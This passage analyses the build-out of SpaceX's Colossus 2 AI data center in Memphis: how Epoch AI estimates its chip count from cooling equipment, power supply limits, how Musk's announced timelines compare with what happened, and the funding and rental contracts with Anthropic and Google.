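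Before granting a preliminary injunction, a court weighs the strength of the case, the harm to each side and the public interest. Brown could stop short of an immediate shutdown by setting earlier retirement dates, limiting how many turbines run at once, or first shutting down those with only basic controls. The last option would still remove most of the capacity, because only 14 of the 58 turbines due to remain in early December have catalysts, and those 14 provide only about 230 megawatts.

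The retirement schedule will reduce the power supply even without a court order. Only 42 of the 69 turbines are allowed to run after New Year's Eve. With a tenth of those 42 down or in reserve, the rest would supply about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly less than the September chips need. The TVA link would bring the total to 2.1 gigawatts, enough for the September chips and one more batch. To run all three batches, SpaceXAI would also need between just over half and all of the permanent plant, and supply problems have already delayed some of that plant's turbines.

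An injunction would therefore disrupt the data center most this winter, before the replacements are ready. If the case is still undecided at the end of May 2027, only 11 temporary turbines will be left to shut down, with a combined capacity of about 0.3 gigawatts.

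## How much of the plan has been carried out?

Musk's schedule called for 990,000 chips at Colossus 2 by the end of November 2026. Outside evidence at that point supported between 550,000 and 585,000, hardly more than the 550,000 he had counted in September. This estimate probably misses some chips, and the true number could be as high as 770,000, but even then only the first of the three batches would have arrived.

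### How outsiders measure the site

Most independent figures come from Epoch AI, which studies the equipment around the buildings because outsiders cannot count the racks inside. Cooling equipment that can remove hundreds of megawatts of heat has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI counts the cooling units and the fans on each unit in images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. It then estimates how much heat one unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model's inputs are the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Multiplying the estimate by the number of units gives the cooling capacity of the whole site. A small part of that capacity goes to heat from lights and power supplies, and the rest corresponds to the IT power. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip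 needs gives the number of chips. Video and thermal images from drones sometimes help show whether the equipment is running.

The model can be very accurate. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, it gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, works out to about 212 megawatts.

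Epoch AI can also estimate power use from the number of chips, if a company discloses it. It multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws and adds 14% for shared equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but companies rarely publish the numbers. SpaceX published them in its prospectus, so Epoch AI had both kinds of evidence for the first three entries in its Colossus 2 series.

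| Date | IT power | Chips this implies | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 110,000 | Prospectus, finished batteries, connected turbines |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 220,000 | Prospectus, first large array of dry coolers |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 440,000 | Prospectus, cooling and turbine capacity |
| November 27, 2026 (date of update) | 1,246 MW | 550,000 to 585,000 | Probably a third building |

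The first three figures in the table come from SpaceX. They exactly match the server power listed in its prospectus plus that 14%. The images provide the dates and a check on the size. For June, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, both a little below the 946 it published.

Epoch AI and SpaceX agree on the first 440,000 chips partly because Epoch AI took its numbers from SpaceX. Epoch AI's check is still of some use, because the missing fans and turbines would have been easy to notice if SpaceX had installed only half the chips it told investors about.

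No filing supports the November figure. Epoch AI raised its estimate by exactly 300 megawatts and 363,000 H100-equivalents, or about 144,000 chips, for a total of 584,000 chips. At SpaceX's slightly higher rate of power per chip, 1,246 megawatts would run almost exactly 550,000 chips. That matches the starting figure Musk gave in September, but Epoch AI seems to have reached it by adding a new building, not the unlisted block of 110,000 chips that is probably in Macrohard.

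The update also moved Colossus 2 to first place in the world by IT power. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 megawatts, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Cooling equipment shows how many chips a building could hold, but the chips may come later. On September 8, 2025, 121 chillers stood outside Macrohard, enough for about 200 megawatts. The Decoder, citing an analysis by SemiAnalysis, reported that this would cool roughly 110,000 GB200s. The first cluster was that size, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't start running until about six weeks later.

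The cooling model also has a wide margin of error, because the same cooling unit removes more heat when its fans run faster. According to Epoch AI, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. The model's results have been between 77% and 118% of the figures Epoch AI could check them against, but this makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust it. Epoch AI claims more cautiously that four out of five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

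A factor of 1.4 either way from 1,246 megawatts gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts. The very bottom of that range isn't plausible for Colossus 2, because the prospectus supports the first 946 megawatts. Most of the doubt is about the latest 300 megawatts and anything SpaceXAI has installed that Epoch AI hasn't seen.

The analysts sometimes misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled machines for water-evaporating towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They have had more evidence at Colossus 2, including drone footage, and an error that large would have contradicted the prospectus.

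Timing is harder to determine because high-resolution pictures are expensive and irregular. The Colossus 2 page listed only five by late June 2026. Free satellite images arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, but they show roofs and cleared land, not fans. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power is still missing. It also warns that some companies call a data center "operational" when the building has electricity, and others when a cluster of chips is working.

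The resulting dates can be too early as well as too late. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running at the data center it operates for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group then moved its date for 600 megawatts there from April 1 to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

None of these figures measures how much electricity a site is using at a given moment. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because chips sit idle and need maintenance. For Colossus 2, that would be 750 to 1,000 of its 1,246 megawatts.

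### Where each batch stood in early December

Musk has said he was aiming to start Gun Range by the end of November and Spam in December. The second batch is therefore probably for Gun Range and the third for Spam, which couldn't be determined from the chip counts alone.

| Batch | Likely building | Musk's date | Epoch AI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Minihard | Around October 1, 2026 | Counted by November 27, 2026, at 300 MW |
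| Second | Gun Range | End of November 2026 | Early February 2027, about 265 MW |
| Third | Spam | Late December 2026, with luck | Early March 2027, about 265 MW |

The first batch arrived sooner than outsiders had expected. Minihard's roof was half finished in mid-June, and in August Epoch AI forecast that the building would be complete on February 25, 2027. By November 27, three months before that date, Epoch AI was counting at least part of the building.

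It is unclear whether Musk met his own date. The November 6 ranking still used the June figure, but that may only mean that nobody had examined a newer picture, so Minihard could have started at any time between early October and late November. If the roof was finished in July, the usual 150 days would end in December. To start in early October, SpaceXAI would have had to finish in about half that time. That is possible for a company this fast, but a start that early would more likely have involved a first group of racks than all 220,000 chips.

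The second batch almost certainly missed its deadline at the end of November. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, no hall was standing at the newest sites in mid-September, about 75 days before that date. SpaceX's fastest time for bringing a cluster online is 91 days, and that was in an existing warehouse. To meet the deadline at Gun Range, it would have had to beat that record and also construct the building.

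Even Epoch AI's forecast of early February for Gun Range assumes rapid work. That is less than five months after mid-September, and Epoch AI normally allows five months just to equip a building once the roof is on.

SpaceXAI has an advantage at Spam because it only has to convert an existing warehouse. ServerNews reported in early November that both new sites were due by the end of the year. If the conversion began around October 31, when Musk published his list of buildings, it would end on January 30 if it took 91 days, or on March 2 if it took 122 days, as Colossus 1 did. The later date is close to Epoch AI's forecast of early March. The work may have started earlier, which would make a December finish less unlikely, but no start date is public.

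### Why Epoch AI's buildings are smaller than Musk's

Musk and Epoch AI disagree about size as well as timing. At the rate in the prospectus, 220,000 GB300s draw about 440 megawatts, not counting shared equipment, but Epoch AI counts only 265 to 300 megawatts for each new building. Using Epoch AI's conversion from power to chips, that is enough for 128,000 to 144,000 GB300s. Epoch AI projects 1,776 megawatts for March, enough to run around 840,000 chips in total, or about 70% of Musk's 1.21 million.

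Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI estimates the capacity of new buildings from their cooling, since no filing gives the number of chips. It did this for Minihard in August, when it expected three more arrays of dry coolers and estimated that the site would gain 585 megawatts, some of it from temporary mobile coolers. The later figure of 300 megawatts could mean that SpaceXAI had installed only part of the cooling when the satellite passed. SpaceXAI has installed cooling in stages before. An array at Macrohard looked almost complete in January 2026 and began operating some time before April.

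Winter may also affect the estimate, because dry coolers remove more heat when the air is colder. If the liquid arrives at 45 degrees Celsius, it is 10 degrees warmer than the air on a 35-degree afternoon and 40 degrees warmer on a 5-degree day in January. A company in a hurry could run more chips over the winter than its coolers could handle in July, and install the remaining coolers by spring. An estimate based on ordinary operating conditions would then be too low for the first few months.

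Neither explanation works well for Gun Range and Spam, because Epoch AI's forecasts are for those buildings once they are finished. Epoch AI may expect them to hold fewer chips than Musk does. Random error is a weak explanation, because 440 megawatts is 1.5 to 1.7 times Epoch AI's figures, and the figures are lower for all three buildings. But one mistaken assumption in Epoch AI's model could affect all three.

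If Epoch AI is right about the dates and Musk about the size of the buildings, Colossus 2 would have 990,000 chips in early February and 1.21 million in early March. If Epoch AI is right about both, the site will need another building to reach a million chips.

### Musk's statement of December 6

Musk wrote on X on December 6 that the IT power capacity of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days, according to *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a report on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. That would put the doubling around January 5, 2027. TMTPost gives the current capacity as 1,246 megawatts and calculates that doubling would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts. It also gives 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle and 824 for Abilene. All three figures match Epoch AI's ranking, but it isn't clear whether Musk quoted them or TMTPost added them.

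Epoch AI expects 1,776 megawatts in March, an increase of 43% in about three months. Musk expects 100% in one.

The statement fits the September plan fairly well. Running 1.21 million chips takes about 2.4 gigawatts by SpaceX's measure and 2.7 by Epoch AI's, so reaching 2.5 gigawatts about a week after the end of the year would mean that all three batches had arrived by then. That is essentially Musk's most optimistic date plus a few days.

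If doubling brings the site to 1.21 million chips, it had about 605,000 when Musk wrote in early December, of which only about 55,000 could have come from the first batch. With that batch complete, the site would have had 770,000, and the remaining two would have increased the total by 57% rather than doubling it. The simplest explanation is that much of the first batch, which Musk had expected around October 1, still wasn't running two months later. He may also have been speaking loosely, or have taken Epoch AI's figure as the starting point without checking it against his own records.

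Adding 1,246 megawatts in 30 days would be about six times as fast as SpaceXAI's fastest stretch so far, when Epoch AI's series rose by 456 megawatts in the 70 days between April 6 and June 15. These averages are a little misleading, because a building adds nothing until SpaceXAI turns it on and then adds a lot at once. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI estimates that computing power rose from 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in the 22 days before September 2, 2024. A sudden jump in January would fit this pattern, though it would require about eight times as many chips.

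Electricity is the bigger obstacle. With efficient cooling, a facility with 2.5 gigawatts of IT power needs 2.7 to 2.9 gigawatts in total. After New Year's Eve, SpaceXAI may run only 42 of its temporary turbines. To reach that total, it would need the TVA link and well over half of the permanent plant by the end of the first week of January, and no public source gives a date for the link. But Musk's word was "capacity", so he could call the site doubled if SpaceXAI had installed the racks by then, even if many of the chips were still off for lack of power.

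### Musk's earlier timetables

The first Colossus is the best evidence for taking Musk's dates seriously. He said it took 122 days to build, and satellite images largely support him. Epoch AI dates the first visible construction, a new road on the old Electrolux site, to April 24, 2024, and the full 100,000 chips to September 2, 131 days later. SpaceX's prospectus compares the 122 days with about two years for an ordinary 100-megawatt data center built from scratch, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. The comparison favors SpaceX because it started with a finished factory, but its build would still be much faster in a fair comparison.

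Musk then promised to double Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips within a few months. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips, which only just fits his loose deadline of "a few months."

His forecasts for Colossus 2 have been much less accurate. In July 2025 he said that the first of 550,000 chips there would start going online in a few weeks, but they took about three months. The site didn't have all 550,000 until September 2026 by his own count, fourteen months after the announcement, and Epoch AI's estimate didn't reach that level until November. Musk had not given a date for the full number, so this isn't strictly a broken promise. But many readers thought all 550,000 chips were about to start, and the first cluster had a fifth of that number.

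Musk was wrong when he announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He also said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, and Epoch AI's figure for the chips themselves was 239 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus lists a combined 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at the end of March, so Colossus 2 alone had at most about 0.7 gigawatts more than two months after Musk's announcement.

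By the most generous measure, which includes power for cooling as well as computing, the site passed one gigawatt in June. Its IT power alone passed one gigawatt between mid-June and late November. At the end of November, seven months after the April target, the site had not reached 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, although its total with cooling was close to that figure and may have been slightly over.

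The Memphis complex also fell short of the size Musk predicted. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI's 'Colossus' data center* (2025) reported his statement that Macrohardrr would bring the complex to almost two gigawatts. When SpaceXAI had equipped the building in June 2026, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 1.5 with the unlisted block in Macrohard. SpaceXAI has had to add more buildings to get near two gigawatts.

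It is still unclear whether the company has met the goal of a million GPUs in Memphis in 2026. Outside evidence supported a total of 780,000 to 815,000 at the end of November, including the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1. If all of the first batch was in place, the total was already exactly one million. Otherwise the company was about a fifth short with a month left, and finishing Minihard would be enough to reach the goal. If the goal is met, it will be the first of Musk's large targets for Memphis to be met on time.

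| What Musk said | When he said it | What happened | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 will double in a few months | September 2024 | Five and a half months | Little or none |
| First chips at Colossus 2 in a few weeks | July 2025 | October 2025 | About two months |
| A third building will bring Memphis to almost 2 GW | December 2025 | 1.3 to 1.5 GW with that building | A quarter to a third too small |
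| Colossus 2 has reached 1 GW | January 2026 | June 2026 at the earliest | Five months or more |
| Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 GW in April | January 2026 | 1.25 GW of IT power in late November | At least seven months |
| One million GPUs in Memphis in 2026 | Before September 2026 | About 0.8 to 1.0 million in late November | Open |

When Musk's predictions for Colossus 2 were clearly wrong, his dates were too early or his capacities too high. His errors were smallest about switching on the first chips and largest about finished totals, perhaps because he tends to announce a cluster's eventual size on the day its first section starts. Still, the chips kept arriving, and the site grew from nothing to the largest in the world in less than two years.

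Epoch AI was right to doubt the one-gigawatt claim in January, but it forecast too slow a schedule for Minihard in August. Its early March date for the last building is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, and the building could be finished sooner. If the December batch is as late as Musk's earlier targets for Colossus 2 were, it will arrive between late February and late summer 2027. The end of that range is after July 14, when SpaceXAI has to shut down its last temporary turbines.

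## What does the expansion cost, and who pays for it?

Adding 660,000 chips to Colossus 2 should cost roughly $54 billion, including buildings and power equipment. SpaceX had enough cash for that after its share sale in June 2026. It has since borrowed another $40 billion for chips that arrive in 2027. Rent from other AI companies, above all Anthropic, is supposed to pay the money back.

### The price of 660,000 chips

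Epoch AI put the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in June 2026, when the site had about 440,000 chips. That is $81,000 per chip, and at the same rate another 660,000 would cost $54 billion. The finished site, with 1.21 million chips, would cost almost $100 billion.

Epoch AI probably calculates its cost figures by multiplying the site's power by a standard rate, not by adding up SpaceX's bills, because the figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at every stage since October 2025. At that rate, the 1.5 gigawatts of added IT power would cost $57 billion, close to the first estimate.

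Merritt's price of $68,000 per chip is lower and comes to $45 billion for all three batches. It seems to cover only the chips and their racks. That would leave about $13,000 per chip for buildings, cooling and power, which is plausible. This is only a rough check, because Merritt is an investor, not a supplier.

SpaceX's accounts show how much the company has spent on equipment and buildings for its AI segment, which it now calls Super Intelligence. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from its prospectus, the second-quarter figure from Fortune (2026), and the third-quarter figure from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

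| Period | Capital spending on AI |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion |
| Total | $52.7 billion |

At Epoch AI's rate, the 550,000 chips that Musk counted in September cost about $45 billion. That leaves $8 billion of SpaceX's spending for the later additions to Colossus 1, work at other sites and early payments for the three batches. So the rate can't be far too low, or SpaceX would have spent more than it did.

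SpaceX expects to spend $35 to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on its October earnings call. Rockets and satellites take about $2.5 billion a quarter, which would leave $32 to $37 billion for AI. Adding third-quarter AI spending brings the six-month total to $49 to $54 billion, about the estimated price of the three batches. But SpaceX is also building in Texas and buying chips for 2027, so either the batches cost less than $54 billion or SpaceX will pay for part of them next year, which would fit a late December batch.

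### Where the money comes from

The first money for the expansion came from shareholders. The Primer Desk, an unsigned site that works from SpaceX's filings, says the share sale raised $85.7 billion. The usual figure is $75 billion, and the difference probably comes from the extra shares, typically up to 15%, that banks may sell when demand is strong. SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities, which would cover the whole September plan with tens of billions left over.

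SpaceX then borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026) reported on October 25 that the deal had closed. Musk described the debt as "primarily callable", which means SpaceX can repay it early and borrow again at a lower rate if interest rates fall. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* adds that the chips should arrive in the first half of 2027. Most of this loan is therefore for the next expansion, though it might also pay for any part of the December batch that is delayed into 2027.

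*SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs led SpaceX's $40 billion debt deal, and that the lowest-rated part would carry an interest rate of about 8.3%. A safer part, at around 7.75%, is backed by some of SpaceX's chips, which the lenders can claim if SpaceX stops paying. That protection shrinks every year because used GPUs lose value as newer ones come out. Both rates were sharply higher than those SpaceX paid on its earlier bonds. At these rates, the interest on $40 billion is a little over $3 billion a year, which equals about one month of Anthropic's rent from December.

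Musk announced the plan in reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that financing trouble and construction delays could leave AI chips idle in 2027. Musk agreed about the danger but thought SpaceX was in a better position than most. Income from Starlink, its satellite internet service, doesn't depend on GPU rentals. Starlink's operating profit in the second quarter was $1.7 billion, about twice the quarterly interest on the new debt.

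Shareholders have been less comfortable with the spending. Fortune reported that SpaceX's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on August 4, when the company disclosed total capital spending of $18.4 billion for one quarter. At that pace, it would spend $73.5 billion in a year, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion. If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, the total for 2026 will be over $80 billion.

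### What the tenants pay

SpaceX rents out computing power under contracts it calls Cloud Services Agreements. The customer pays a fixed monthly fee for a set amount of capacity, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once an initial period is over.

| Customer | Capacity | Monthly price | Runs until | Earliest possible end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | About 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Early November 2026 |
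| Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Larger, with full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion | 2029 | April 2027 for one agreement, about the end of May for the other |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | June 2029 | Around April 1, 2027 |

The Anthropic deal has changed several times, and each change has tied the two companies together for longer. The first public version of SpaceX's prospectus, from May 20, allowed either party to leave on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period (Willison, 2026). The contract was then worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June 12, the prospectus included a three-month minimum before either party could give notice. The current terms appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its own share sale. In *Anthropic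 and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the total had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. It also found that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

SmokingJoe's web forum post *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (2026) copies Google's terms from a SpaceX filing of June 5. The full fee began in October 2026, and either party can give notice after December 31. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reported that Google could also end the contract if SpaceX had not delivered the chips by September 30, with a one-month grace period. Google was still a customer at the end of October, so SpaceX presumably delivered them.

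Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, or $11.50 an hour, while Anthropic's June contract averaged $3,800 a month. Much of the gap comes from the hardware, since about 220,000 of Anthropic's GPUs were in Colossus 1, where most of the chips were older. But if Anthropic paid Google's price for its other 105,000 GPUs, it paid only $1,700 a month for each one in Colossus 1. That is a fifth of Google's price for chips that can do roughly 40% as much arithmetic. Probably either Anthropic got a discount for renting a whole building or Google paid extra to get new chips quickly.

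The October terms add $1.85 billion a month to Anthropic's bill. At Google's price, that would rent about 220,000 GPUs, the size of one of Musk's batches. The match could be a coincidence, because Anthropic may be paying a different price. If Anthropic is taking that many of the added chips, SpaceXAI and its smaller customers would have about 785,000 of the 1.44 million at the two sites, rather than the million that the June contracts would have left them.

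A smaller tenant, the start-up Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Its contract is worth $6.3 billion. SpaceX bought another tenant, Cursor, for $60 billion, according to ICTbusiness. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) wrote in October, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, that the purchase had closed and that SpaceX had paid in its own shares. The purchase therefore took no cash from the chip budget, but Cursor's use of Colossus 2 no longer brings in outside rent.

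Microsoft may also have come close to leasing capacity from SpaceX. The Information reported in *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* that the two companies held talks over the summer, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither company has announced an agreement.

### How much depends on Anthropic

SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion. Of this, $5.0 billion (34.5%) came from one buyer of computing power, which SpaceX identifies only as "Customer B" in its filing. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that Customer B is Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

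The payments support the report. Customer B paid about $1.7 billion a month, which is between Anthropic's June and October prices. An amount in that range is expected while SpaceX is still delivering the added capacity. No other known tenant pays nearly as much.

Customer B also accounts for two-thirds of the AI segment's $7.6 billion in revenue. AI brought in more than Starlink for the first time that quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue will probably grow. It will exceed 40% if both Anthropic and Google pay in full and the rest of SpaceX's business stays the same. The next-largest customer in the third quarter, probably several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6%, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨).

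### Why rent chips to competitors?

Musk was at first reluctant to rent out Colossus 1, according to The Information, and the initial reason for renting it seems to have been technical. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 together with its newer data centers, because the connections between them were too slow and the building held a mixture of chips. Mixed chips are awkward for one very large training run, but Anthropic could use them for many smaller jobs.

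The income soon became a reason in itself to rent out computing. In the first quarter of 2026, before any of these contracts, the AI segment lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, The Decoder reports. Revenue from Grok could not cover the cost of Colossus 2. Two quarters later, the segment made a profit. Refusing to rent to Anthropic would have slowed that competitor only a little, since it also buys computing from Amazon, Google and smaller suppliers, and SpaceX would have lost the income that pays for its own chips.

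The short notice period lets SpaceX take the chips back within months of the first permitted date if Grok needs more computing power. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic’s". The drawback is that the chips make Claude and Google's models better or cheaper in the meantime. Musk seems to have decided that owning the most chips matters more in the long run than denying them to rivals today.

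### What happens if a tenant leaves or rents fall?

At the end of May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX why it had not published its full contracts with Anthropic. A company has to file contracts on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX wrote back that it did not depend on these, partly because either side could cancel, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". At the time, Customer B was about to provide 19.5% of second-quarter revenue. The reply looks weaker now that the share is over a third and the notice periods start later.

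SpaceX can easily redeploy the chips as long as computing power is scarce. At Epoch AI's rate, a batch of 220,000 chips costs about $18 billion.

| Monthly rent per chip | Yearly income from one batch | Time to recover $18 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8,400 (Google's price) | $22 billion | 10 months |
| $4,200 | $11 billion | 20 months |
| $2,100 | $5.5 billion | Over 3 years |

These times leave out interest, staff and electricity. Electricity has little effect, because even at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the half gigawatt that a batch needs would cost about $440 million a year, or 2% of the income at Google's price.

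At that price the business is very profitable, and it would survive if rents halved. A fall to a quarter of that price would be much worse, because the chips would be three years old before the rent covered their cost, and newer chips would by then do the same work with less power. SpaceX also faces a risk if Google leaves within the first ten months. If Google left around April 1, it would have paid about $5.5 billion in full monthly fees for chips that cost $9 billion. SpaceX would still have the chips, but it would have to find another tenant at the market rent at the time.

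The two dangers are likely to occur together, because Anthropic is most likely to leave when it can get computing power more cheaply elsewhere, which is also when SpaceX would have trouble finding a replacement at the old price. A tenant could also use its right to leave with 90 days' notice to negotiate a discount. The $120.5 billion is therefore better understood as a maximum than as money SpaceX can count on. SpaceX's own accounting seems consistent with this. ICTbusiness reports $14.1 billion in contracted cloud agreements for the second quarter, although the headline values of the Anthropic, Google and Reflection deals added up to about $80 billion. The smaller number is about what one would expect if it includes only payments that customers cannot cancel.

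However, Anthropic has strong reasons to stay through most of 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of other computing arrangements in the company's revised filing that are conditional or can still be terminated. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027. Its firmer long-term commitments, to suppliers including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, should come to about $46 billion in the year to that date. The SpaceX contracts cost $37 billion a year at the full rate, so giving them up in the spring would leave a very large gap in Anthropic's computing capacity.

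Other companies that rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are already struggling. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped lending to those without substantial other revenue, and predicted that most of the more than 200 neoclouds would not survive. Their failure could help SpaceX by removing competitors. But if buyers get the failed companies' chips cheaply, they can charge less than SpaceX does.

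### Nvidia as the only supplier

For Nvidia, the three batches are worth about $45 billion in sales at Merritt's price, though part of that goes to the companies that build the servers and racks. They are a fairly small part of what SpaceX wants. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they told clients in June that an order for another 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. That would be four to eight times as large as the order for the 660,000 chips, which draw 1.3 gigawatts by SpaceX's measure.

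Musk said in August that the entire expansion through 2027 would run on Nvidia hardware, mainly the coming Vera Rubin generation, which he considers the best design available. The Decoder calculates that this could take more than two million Rubin GPUs. Other AI companies spread their risk across suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, and OpenAI has also ordered from AMD.

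SpaceX has practical reasons to stay with one supplier, apart from the quality of the chips. Its engineers can reuse the same racks, cooling and network design in each building, which saves time because the company tries to finish each one in four or five months. Nvidia's chips are also the easiest to rent out, since most AI software already runs on them, so lenders will accept them as collateral. But a delay at Nvidia would hold up every SpaceX site at once, and SpaceX has little leverage over the price.

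Nvidia sometimes profits from the tenants too. It has invested in Reflection, which uses the money it raises to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX. SpaceX buys those chips from Nvidia. Constantin describes Nvidia as being on both sides of the trade. The sums are small compared with Anthropic's, but Nvidia's own money partly funds this kind of demand, which would disappear quickly if investors lost interest in AI start-ups.

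### From Colossus 2 to 13 gigawatts

The September plan is an early step in a much larger one. On October 20, SpaceX raised Musk's August target for the end of 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, 10 of which would be added in 2027. That leaves about 3 gigawatts to be in place by the end of 2026. If Musk's chips arrive on time, the two Colossus sites would account for most of that, because their 1.44 million chips would draw about 2.7 gigawatts. Colossus 2 would provide less than a fifth of the 13 gigawatts.

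Knuhtsen and colleagues make the most detailed case that this is possible. They compare the target to all the data center capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026. In early November they counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and had identified sites for more than nine, including land at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket base in Texas. They also expect a data center at TeraFab, a chip factory that Musk plans elsewhere in the state. Their evidence includes satellite images and local filings. They sell this data to investors, who are more interested in a boom than a delay, but they would lose customers if such a public claim proved wrong.

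Colossus 2's past growth is the best evidence against the schedule. By Epoch AI's count, it gained about 700 megawatts of IT power in the eight months between October 2025 and June 2026. Adding 10 gigawatts in twelve months would mean growing more than nine times as fast. SpaceX can work on many sites at once, but each site needs its own power supply.

Paying for the expansion may be harder than building it. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the 13-gigawatt target would require at least $225 billion in 2027. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt for Colossus 2, ten gigawatts would cost about $410 billion. Even the lower estimate is $56 billion a quarter, about 50% more than SpaceX plans to spend in the last quarter of 2026. The known tenants would pay about $50 billion over the whole year. SpaceX would have to raise most of the rest from shareholders or from lenders who already want 8% interest.

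Musk says revenue will grow as fast as costs. On the October call, he predicted annualized revenue (the latest month or quarter scaled up to a year) of "somewhere between $500 billion and $1 trillion" by the end of 2027. He called the prediction "crazy", but it is consistent with Google's price per chip. At that price, a gigawatt earns about $50 billion a year, so 13 gigawatts would earn $650 billion. Knuhtsen and colleagues use a more cautious figure of over $300 billion for ten gigawatts.

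Both forecasts depend on customers paying something near today's prices for several times as much computing power. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett believes the buildout cannot pay off unless companies outside the technology industry become customers. SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such companies, and all of its large known tenants are AI developers. Google paid $11.50 an hour because chips were scarce in the summer of 2026, and expansion by SpaceX and other companies is what is most likely to end that scarcity.

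## What could the added computing power do?

With all 1.21 million chips, Colossus 2 would have about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times as much computing power as any rival site is likely to have at the start of 2027. In three months, one of its new buildings could do about six times the arithmetic that went into Grok 4, xAI's main model of 2025. It is much less certain that this would make Grok the best model, because SpaceX rents out many of the chips and a good model needs more than computing power.

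### The largest AI data centers

Colossus 2 was probably the most powerful AI data center in the world before Musk announced the expansion. Epoch AI estimated its computing power at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August and raised the estimate to about 1.48 million in November. The table's figures for the other sites come from data Epoch AI compiled around June, so most are forecasts.

| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Later stage |
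| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1.48 million (late November) | 3.1 million with all of Musk's chips |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million (October) | |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million (November) | |
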